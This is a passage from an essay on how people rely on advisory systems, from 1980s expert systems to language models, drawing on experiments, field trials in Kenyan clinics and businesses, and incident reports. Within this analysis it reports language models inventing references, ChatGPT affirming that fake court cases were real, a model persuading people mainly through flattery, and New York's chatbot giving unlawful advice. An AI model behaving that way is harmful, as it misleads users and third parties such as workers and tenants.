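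That can still be an improvement. If overruling wrong advice counts as a success, the success rate rose from 62% to 67%, because the adviser was usually right. If people had behaved the same way, the richer display would have lowered the success rate only if the adviser had been right less than about 47% of the time. A convincing explanation therefore helps in ordinary cases but hurts in cases outside the adviser's competence, where a manager most needs a warning.

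### Sources and warnings

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments in which explanations could increase people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while cited sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest this is because a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make the answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

This protection was much weaker when physicians using CORA judged that a source supported its wrong answer. In 48 decisions, a physician began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

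These numbers are small, and a physician who was already half persuaded may have judged a source more generously. But the pattern makes sense, and a business should expect to see it. If the wholesaler's adviser retrieves last year's credit policy and cites the 15% limit, a conscientious clerk who opens the document will find that limit there. Checking the source would expose an invented limit, but it makes this outdated one look more reliable.

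General warnings do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. More specific information seems to work better. In another experiment they cite, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people in three fields catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately. For the wholesaler, "this system has no information on recent bankruptcies, so check the customer's largest buyer" would probably be more useful than a general notice that it can make mistakes.

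*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings for individual cases. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light whose colour came from the average rating of three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

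This is encouraging, but planted errors are easier for the method to catch than a model's own mistakes. A researcher inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so the three other models had no particular tendency to make the same mistakes and could easily object. When a model goes wrong by itself, other models may make the same mistake because they learned from much the same text. If they all recommend the same fashionable strategy, the light will be green even if the strategy is bad.

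### Experience

The theory of technology dominance predicts that experts will cope better than novices with a fallible adviser. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a test of this prediction in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images used to look for breast cancer). As they rated each one, they saw a suggestion that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

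Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got over half of these images wrong. Jussupow and colleagues cite an earlier mammogram study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

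So the confidence of Will's experts was not specific to engineering or to 1991. Experience helps people resist wrong advice but doesn't make them immune to it, and it can also lead them to reject correct advice. Jussupow and colleagues note that people who see themselves as experts tend to be overconfident and often reject a system's advice, including when it is right.

In one set of experiments, 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians thought aloud while diagnosing patients with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Their wrong decisions often came from failing to monitor their own reasoning or the system's. Some physicians relied on beliefs instead of the patient's data, and others searched for information too superficially. The system read images and was not a language model, but a manager reading a strategy paper could make either mistake.

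Experience may protect managers less than it protects radiologists. A radiologist has seen thousands of mammograms and has usually learned later which patients had cancer. A manager deciding on a second acquisition has much less relevant experience and, however senior, is closer to the novice in Arnold's experiment.

Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) argue in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* that prolonged use of intelligent systems invariably erodes professional skill. If so, future experts will have less of the experience that protects today's experts. "Invariably" is a strong claim, and experiments that last an afternoon can't test it.

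### Displayed rules and conversation

Expert systems gave a conclusion with some rules behind it, while language models write in paragraphs and answer objections. Nobody seems to have given people the same wrong advice in both forms, so it isn't known which persuades more. The experiments do show that each form has its own power to persuade.

The best evidence on conversation comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, which were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it had always been right for some people and always wrong for others. They used the last conversation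 to measure how much people relied on the model.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. The difference between 48% and 38% was not reliable, which suggests that people learned nothing about the adviser's quality from arguing with it.

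Some of this is not over-reliance as defined here, because many participants could not have known the advice was wrong. The experiment, especially the version without feedback, is therefore a fair model of a manager asking about an unfamiliar market.

Conversation was also substantially more persuasive than a static line that named an answer and gave no reasons. Such a line is a poor substitute for a list of rules, though, because rules at least look like reasons. In a further experiment, the language model persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers did so 65% of the time. This is consistent with the 1998 finding by Dijkstra and colleagues that people thought machines more objective. But they kept the arguments identical and changed only the supposed source, while here the model and the humans wrote their own arguments. The gap could reflect the model's skill at arguing as much as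 people's faith in machines. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, which is a concern for anyone whose adviser already tends to agree with them.

When an expert system displayed its rules, a careful reader could at least see what the program had taken into account, which a language model's fluent paragraphs don't show. But Dijkstra's study of 36 people suggests that many users of expert systems never read that carefully.

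### Right advice that people ignored

Most experiments on advice study people who trust it too much, but trusting it too little also leads to mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overruled the adviser in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those. In the 171 cases where a physician started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, the physician's final answer was still wrong 61 times.

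Something similar may explain the disappointing result of a well-known randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine access to GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews work of this kind, reports that this access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did very well when the researchers tested it alone. In a later trial on how to treat patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Three decades earlier, players of ADGAME also made better decisions without saving time.

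Disbelief is only one possible reason why a person with an adviser does worse than the adviser alone. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public consulted leading language models about medical scenarios. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources. Users may have left out an important fact, or missed the right answer among several that the model mentioned.

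ADGAME's players mostly didn't ask for advice. The physicians with GPT-4 could consult it whenever they wanted, and the participants in the CORA experiment saw the advice automatically. Not asking for advice is different from disregarding it, and an experiment that shows everyone the advice can measure only how people treat it once they see it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes the City Manager Game, which separates the two. Players forecast figures for a city, with advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. In one part of the game the advice appears automatically. In another, players can see the personal AI's forecast only if they type in a code before time runs out, so the researchers can count how many do.

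## Field trials in working organisations

People in a laboratory have little to do except answer the question in front of them. At work, a doctor with a full waiting room may never consult an advisory system, and a shopkeeper may like its advice but not act on it. Trials in working organisations capture these effects, and some measure results such as burst appendices and monthly profits.

### Abdominal pain in British hospitals

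Doctors have to decide whether to operate on patients who arrive at hospital with sudden abdominal pain. An inflamed appendix may burst if they wait, but the operation may turn out to be unnecessary. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tested a program for this decision in eight British centres, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients.

The program compared each patient with records of 6,000 earlier ones using Bayes's theorem, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It had no hand-written rules, so it was not an expert system. Suppose 30 patients in 100 have appendicitis, and the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen in 70% of those and in 10% of the others. Then 21 patients have both appendicitis and the symptom, and 7 have the symptom without appendicitis, so a patient with the symptom has a 75% chance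 of appendicitis (21 out of 28).

The trial therefore provides no evidence about the cost of writing rules or how rules interfere with each other. In other respects the program resembled the hospital expert systems of its time. It covered one narrow problem, somebody had to enter the findings in a fixed form, and a junior doctor could ignore the result.

Most centres compared about a year before the system arrived with two years of using it.

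| | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis was right | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis was right after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendices that had burst before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decisions that delayed necessary surgery by a day or otherwise endangered the patient | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance. The other improvements are too large for that, but they could still have causes other than the system, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effects from those of anything else that changed in the meantime.

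To find out how much the computer itself contributed, four of the centres divided 112 doctors into groups that received different parts of the package. A paper form, which made the doctor record the same findings for every patient, raised the accuracy of first diagnoses from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8%, about 8 points more, and those who also received feedback on their own performance reached at least 68%. Adams and colleagues do not report a separate accuracy in their text for doctors who had the form and feedback but no computer, the group that would best show whether the hospitals needed the program.

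The program's most probable diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it. Sutton later tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals (*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, 1989). It was right in 48% to 59% of them, against 65% for the clinicians, and he concluded that programs of this kind had no useful role. In his review of the field, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), he credited much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on those.

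Sutton's result and the large improvement in the multi-centre trial are compatible. A program that is right 55% of the time can help a junior doctor who is right 46% of the time and mislead a colleague who is right 65% of the time. By Lehner's reasoning, the more accurate doctor benefits only by recognising which of the program's answers to reject. The results may also differ because the Scottish patients were harder to diagnose or the scoring was stricter.

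### What happened when the project staff left

Doctors in the multi-centre trial had agreed to take part, but they used the computer themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where the trial encouraged them to. A research assistant ran it in another 29.6%. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards, about 30% said it took too much time when they were busy.

In centres that employed an assistant, usually part-time, the assistant cost more than the computer. Over two years, an assistant cost about £6,000, while the computer cost £3,500, including £500 a year for maintenance. Even if all eight centres had employed an assistant, the total would have been about £76,000, well below the direct savings of £210,000 that Adams and colleagues estimated from fewer operations and shorter stays.

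Good results elsewhere were not enough to keep the program in use. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England tried it in 1987, and only two still used it routinely after 12 months. Interviews pointed to senior doctors who did not support the program, junior doctors who disliked it, and too little clerical help. All three match the managerial causes in Gill's survey of commercial expert systems. After an earlier trial of the method in Leeds ended in 1972, surgeons' results drifted back towards their old level, so the trial had not taught them to do as well without it.

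### An adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in 2023 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*). Most farmed or sold food or clothes, and their average monthly profit was about 19,550 shillings, roughly $150. The researchers gave 322 of them, chosen at random, a GPT-4 business assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. One coffee seller asked how to refuse credit politely, and a hotel owner asked what to do about items that kept disappearing.

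The owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the assistant was introduced and four in the roughly three months after. On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect. But it lowered the performance of businesses that had been below the median by nearly 10%, and may have raised the performance of those above the median by over 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect) was 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones.

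Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, so Otis and colleagues traced the difference in their results to which advice they acted on. The assistant most often recommended things that could apply to almost any shop, such as community engagement, market research and loyalty programmes. In the researchers' illustration, it suggests both discounting prices, which hurts the business, and renting out new gaming accessories, which helps it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026) argues that the weaker owners lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading advice.

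This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly, because the researchers did not randomly assign which suggestions owners followed. They also surveyed owners on seven possible mechanisms, including management practices, time management and innovation, and found no reliable average effect on any of them after correction. Weaker businesses may have had less money to carry out good suggestions, or been less able to absorb the cost of a failed one.

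In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, the weaker participants gained the most when GPT-4 was good at the task, since a consultant could get a good grade by copying its answer. In Kenya, the suggestions varied in quality and the assistant could not see the business, so the owner had to choose among them. A manager asking about strategy is closer to the owner's position than to the consultant's. The Kenyan result fits Arnold's finding that advice made novices more biased and experts less so, and it weakens the hope that an adviser will make up for a manager's inexperience.

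### An automatic check in Penda's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients see clinical officers who have completed three years of academic training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda used both rules and a language model within six years. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees into its electronic records to remind officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, helped by other quality programmes. The trees worked for the conditions they covered, but they covered too few of patients' problems.

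In February 2024, Penda added a language model that commented on a visit when the officer pressed a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The next version, AI Consult, ran automatically whenever an officer finished a section of the patient's record. GPT-4o reviewed the section and returned a green tick, an optional yellow warning or a red alert. Officers had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they still made every decision.

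Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool graded the records of 5,666 visits. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

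The graders judged the written record, and the tool prompted officers to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement may come from better notes rather than better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

### Getting staff to act on alerts

Penda also ran AI Consult for the clinicians without access, without showing them its alerts, so it could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, which means that clinicians with access were largely missing or ignoring the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors that month was 4%, small enough to be chance.

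The tool slowed down when many officers used it at once, so Penda's engineers rewrote the code to bring the average reply under three seconds. Penda also chose respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, showed officers their own record of unresolved alerts, and ranked them against their peers. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The worst tenth of users did not improve much, and some seem to have disengaged altogether.

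Coaching an officer to act on alerts makes sense only if the alerts are good. The graders' verdicts on the same visits can be used to check the tool's final colour, including on visits where the officer could not see it.

| Tool's final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were informative, but about a third of the treatment plans marked green contained an error that the graders considered clinically meaningful. The graders agreed with each other only modestly, so the true figure is uncertain. Still, a green tick beside a flawed plan gives the officer no warning, and the officer may take it as approval. In one of the study's safety reports, the tool did not flag the error when an officer prescribed a drug unsuitable for the first three months of pregnancy.

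### Better records, similar patients

When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could be chance, and only about 38% of patients answered. Patients are also poor judges of treatment. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), probably because many had come for medicine.

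Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a larger test of patient outcomes, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with it to one more.

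The tool did improve the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were significantly more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used the tool. The tool cost about four cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

A panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and what officers did about them. It judged 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 634 of these involved sound advice, since only 82 of the alerts were rated neutral or worse. Failure to follow good advice was a much bigger problem here than over-reliance.

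The researchers offered staff no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda did in the second part of the 2025 study, so this trial is a better guide to what happens when an organisation installs an adviser and leaves staff to decide whether to use it. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended. If some officers in the control group had just spent ten weeks with the tool, they may have kept good habits they learned from it, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

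### Smaller gains than in the laboratory

Language models have shown weaker results in the field than in the best laboratory studies. Physicians who saw CORA's answers made about 40% fewer errors, while officers at Penda made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. CORA's physicians had to look at each answer, whereas Penda's officers had patients waiting and could dismiss an alert. Better decisions also improve patient outcomes less than they improve scores for decision quality. About 98% of Penda's patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so better advice could improve outcomes only slightly.

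The harm was smaller too, at least on average. In the trial in Pakistan, researchers planted errors in half the recommendations, whereas about 4% of Penda's red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. AI Consult also commented on decisions the officer had already written down, so an officer who ignored it was no worse off than without it. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had no such safeguard. They asked open questions of an assistant whose only information about their businesses was what they typed, and the weaker half lost money.

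The abdominal pain trial produced larger gains than most laboratory experiments, but its junior doctors initially got less than half of their diagnoses right, and about half of the gain came from a paper form.

### What a few months cannot show

None of these trials lasted long enough to test upkeep properly. The Penda trials each ran for less than three months, and the tool's developers were on hand to repair it. Officers were already asking for closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines and for current advice on pregnant women. Somebody will have to revise the guideline summaries in the tool's instructions whenever the guidelines change. The 2026 results also come from the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as its leading model before the results were published.

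Field trials can also miss rare, severe errors. Reviewers linked no serious adverse event to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients in its group. When a sample contains no cases, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of patients, which here is about one in 1,560. Penda handles 400,000 visits a year, so the result is compatible with anything from zero to about 250 serious harms a year. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

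Rare benefits are just as hard to detect. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and says that, without the tool, she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A 14-day measure of treatment failure might miss this benefit, because the child could have seemed well for much longer.

One-off strategic decisions are harder to test. The Kenyan experiment could compare hundreds of shops because their owners make small decisions all the time and see the effect on profits within weeks. Suppose that half of all acquisitions succeed and that an adviser raises this to 60%, a large improvement. A trial would need about 380 companies with the adviser and 380 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would then have to wait several years to learn which acquisitions had succeeded,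 and by then the supplier would almost certainly have retired the model.

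## Incident reports and post-mortems

Trials like those at Penda are too small to catch rare errors, and nobody seems to have run one on acquisitions. Journalists, judges and hospital engineers later find some of the errors that trials miss and write about them. These accounts cover real decisions but leave out errors that nobody noticed. It therefore matters how long each failure lasted, what exposed it and who bore the consequences.

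### An alert that stopped firing

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often disturbs the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year, so a rule in its records system suggested a test for any patient who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40.

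In November 2009 the drug's code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) explains why the fault was hard to notice. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their doctors still got the alert. Patients who started later had the new code, but the rule applied only after a year on the drug, so the fault had no effect during that year. After that, the alerts dwindled as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started it.

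The fault lasted more than three years, until February 2013. One of the researchers was demonstrating the system for a comparison of products and happened to pick this alert as his example. It failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it, and the staff corrected the rule the next day. The alert had fired 23,519 times during the fault, against an expected 33,293, so 9,774 alerts, or about 29%, were missing. The number of patients who missed a reminder is smaller, because the same patient can trigger the alert several times. Wright and colleagues do not estimate how many were harmed.

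The rule's medical content stayed correct, so a specialist rereading it would not have found the fault. People working on another part of the records system caused it, and they had no reason to think about thyroid tests. PEIRS, the laboratory adviser in Sydney, also failed because of a change in someone else's software, but everybody knew because it stopped completely.

A language-model adviser could fail in the same gradual way. Suppose the timber wholesaler replaces its accounting software, and the field for late invoices is now blank for every new customer. The model may treat the blank as a clean record and describe a new customer as paying on time. Established customers still have their histories, so nearly all the advice would look normal for the first few months.

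### Missing alerts and absurd ones

The researchers then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts fired each day and looked for odd patterns. They describe four malfunctions, including the one with amiodarone.

| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | A drug code changed | 9,774 missing | Over three years | A chance demonstration |
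| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two stray conditions to the rule | 176,708 missing | 850 days | The graph, after the fault had ended |
| All reminders | A software upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days | Users, immediately |
| Drugs that prevent clots in heart patients | An outside service for classifying drugs broke down | 69,592 too many | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |

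Someone added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status to the lead-testing rule but did not say which values should match, so the program treated both as false and the rule never applied. The researchers suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording the change. State law requires the test, yet apparently nobody noticed when the reminder stopped working or when it started again. The official log showed no change to the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was also faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

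The faulty upgrade was much easier to spot because it filled the record of a healthy two-month-old boy with suggestions for a mammogram, a cervical smear and a cholesterol test. Doctors will report suggestions like these to the computer department, but they don't report reminders that fail to appear.

Hospitals nevertheless rely mainly on such calls. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 doctors in charge of computer systems at American healthcare organisations, and 24 said that users' reports had revealed malfunctions, while nine mentioned ongoing testing. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and none was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so these shares may not hold for hospitals in general. The researchers could find only two earlier published reports of similar malfunctions, both more than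 20 years old, but their survey shows that the lack of published incidents did not mean the systems were working.

Later studies found the same problem. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from various organisations, some with false alerts and some with missing ones. A common cause was that a list of ways to take a drug included some that deliver little of it to the rest of the body, as many skin creams do. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) still lists changes in medical guidance, working routines, software and hospital policy among the causes of malfunctions.

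A language model almost always answers, so its equivalent of a missing alert is a missing caveat. After an update, the wholesaler's adviser might stop referring doubtful cases to the manager, and the clerks would see only approvals. The Boston method could catch this. If the wholesaler plotted the share of cases referred each week, a fall from 12% to 3% would stand out. But the method detects only changes, so it would miss the problem if the adviser had never warned about customers who depend on a single buyer.

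### A system the crew rejected

Some post-mortems concern advisory systems that people didn't use. These can be harder to interpret because witnesses may disagree about whether the system failed. Sloane's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by the United States Navy* (AI Magazine, 1991) examines an aircraft carrier whose crew rejected a technically sophisticated system. Sloane blamed the decision to make the users develop it, which conflicted with running a warship. He also blamed the technology, which either did not suit the crew's tasks or seemed unsuitable to the ship's experts.

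The ship was almost certainly the USS Carl Vinson, where in 1981 the Navy installed ZOG, a menu-driven database from Carnegie Mellon University, on 28 small computers. ZOG served as the interface for AIRPLAN, a rule-based expert system that tracked each aircraft's fuel and recommended what to do as situations arose, including emergencies.

The Navy's own researchers judged ZOG much more favorably. In *The ZOG Technology Demonstration Project*, Van Matre, Moy and McCann (1984) studied the system during the ship's first cruise in 1983. They reported that attitudes were generally quite positive and that use had grown, with about 30 active users, mostly heads of departments and divisions. They concluded that ZOG should move immediately to the next stage of development, but also reported that the hardware was not reliable enough for a carrier.

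*Shipboard Non-Tactical Computer Systems of the U.S. Navy* (McMican and Richards, 1985), a thesis by two naval officers, puts more weight on the faults. The Navy had installed the computers without shock absorbers or protection from voltage spikes, and by the end of the cruise only 19 were working. The developers could take a month to answer a mailed question. AIRPLAN was popular with the people who ran flight operations, but nobody could rely on it in an emergency, when its advice would have mattered most.

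ZOG's designers had planned to organise its functions around the ship's manual of regulations, but even the Navy's favourable evaluation found the manual unsuitable. UIA's *Inflexible computer systems*, an entry in an encyclopedia of world problems, explains that few sailors used ZOG because few followed procedures in as much detail as the manual sets out. For example, the regulations specify the exact spacing of landing aircraft, but in practice controllers used other criteria. XCON had the same problem when it added missing parts to orders.

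The computer failures were obvious from the start, and the ship's technicians bore much of the burden of repairs. The officers who built their own parts of the database also had extra work, because they did it after finishing their main duties. The mismatch between the manual and the work was harder to see. McMican and Richards warned that low use of the regulations section might only reflect the low priority that ships give to writing such manuals.

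The verdicts differ partly because the writers asked different questions. The Navy's researchers asked whether a technology could move quickly from a laboratory to a ship, and it did. Sloane asked why the crew turned it down. A company reviewing its own language-model project can ask either question, but quick deployment is easier to demonstrate than acceptance by users.

### Invented references

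The best-documented failures of language models in professional advice involve sources that don't exist. In 2025 the Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that Deloitte's review contained three nonexistent academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

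The report was dated 4 July, and the press first raised concerns about it seven weeks later, on 22 August, according to a letter from Australia's Department of Finance. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, show that the errors came to light when a welfare academic told a journalist about a large number of them, including a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The footnote looked real because it gave a title, a publisher and page numbers. The emails also show that in their next enquiry, on 27 August, the journalist questioned the report's citations of court cases.

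Fortune (2025) identifies the academic as Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University. Someone outside the field could have read the same footnote without questioning it. The department's officials had the 237-page report for weeks and evidently did not look up the references.

In a corrected version, Deloitte later disclosed its use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm refunded part of its fee, and the taxpayer bore the rest of the cost.

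The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since a consultant can attach a bad footnote to a sound conclusion. The report looked more reliable once Deloitte had removed the footnotes exposed as false, but nobody had published a comparable check of its recommendations.

Courts find such inventions faster because opposing lawyers have a motive to check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers for a passenger filed a brief citing several nonexistent decisions that ChatGPT had supplied. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the decisions. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

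Similar cases followed in many countries. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. It lists decisions in which a court dealt with material invented by AI, so it omits false citations that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up. It also does not record how many accurate filings lawyers drafted with the same tools.

In October 2025, intelligence from West Midlands Police in Britain supported a decision to bar supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a game in Birmingham. The intelligence described a match against West Ham that never took place, though the decision also rested on other evidence and might have been the same without it. In January 2026 the chief constable told a parliamentary committee that Microsoft's Copilot had produced the false item. Anyone with a list of football results could have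 caught the mistake, but the force took about three months to trace it to Copilot because the chief constable had believed that it came from a Google search.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for small businesses in October 2023, promising "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (The City, 2024). About five months later, reporters from The Markup and The City, a local news outlet, tested the chatbot and published the unlawful advice it had given.

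Wilkins reports in *Fight City Hall* that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and shopkeepers that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Wilkins describes the answer about tips as a wrong analysis of information that the chatbot had just given, so the error was not simply a gap in the documents. Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot* adds that the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

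Waiters and tenants, who had never used the chatbot, stood to lose most from this advice. A business that followed it also risked breaking the law. The published examples come from the reporters' own questions, so they do not show how many real users got such answers or acted on them.

Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reported that the city still had the chatbot on its official website days after its errors were exposed. A notice added to the page told users to check every answer against the links provided and not to treat the answers as legal advice. Shopkeepers who ask the chatbot because they don't know the regulations gain little from it if they have to read them anyway.

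The notice was also meant to shift responsibility to the user. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a 2022 legal study of faulty advisory systems in medicine, distinguishes user errors encouraged by a system's screen design from errors in the system itself. By that distinction, the answer about tips was a system error, regardless of the notice.

The chatbot lasted almost two more years. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he was ending it while looking for savings, and put its cost at around half a million dollars. Building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, the wider project to put city services online. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* concluded that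 the city had managed the project poorly and had spent $100 million on it so far.

The program's faults took five months to come to light, and the city took another 22 months to close it, by which time there was a new mayor and a budget gap. Gill's survey of expert systems found that many working programs ended because the organisation's priorities changed. In New York, the city's earlier priorities had kept a faulty program running.

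### Errors a reader can check

Readers could have identified all these language model errors from evidence available at the time, without waiting to see how any decision turned out. They could have checked whether the book exists, for example, or whether the law lets an employer take tips. But checking may take a specialist, as it did with the Deloitte footnotes, or a reason to be suspicious, which New York's shopkeepers lacked.

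A recommendation can be poor without containing any false statement. The generic advice to the wholesaler about opening a yard in a port town, for example, could be wrong only by comparison with what the company might have done instead. No reference work contains that comparison, so the error is uncheckable, at least for the person who has to decide. A citation of last year's policy is partly checkable, because the document exists but is out of date.

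A single bad outcome is also weak evidence that an adviser is poor. Suppose that 50% of a company's acquisitions fail with a poor adviser and 40% fail with a good one. If the board thinks its adviser is equally likely to be good or poor, a failed acquisition raises the chance that the adviser is poor only from 50% to 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9). The board could reasonably blame the market, the price or the new management, and nobody would write a post-mortem about the adviser.

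Nobody seems to have published an account of a board that followed a language model's poor strategic advice and traced losses to that advice. The lack of published cases is weak evidence about how often this happens, partly because companies have good reasons to keep such episodes private, just as British firms in the 1980s restricted what they told surveyors about their most valuable expert systems.

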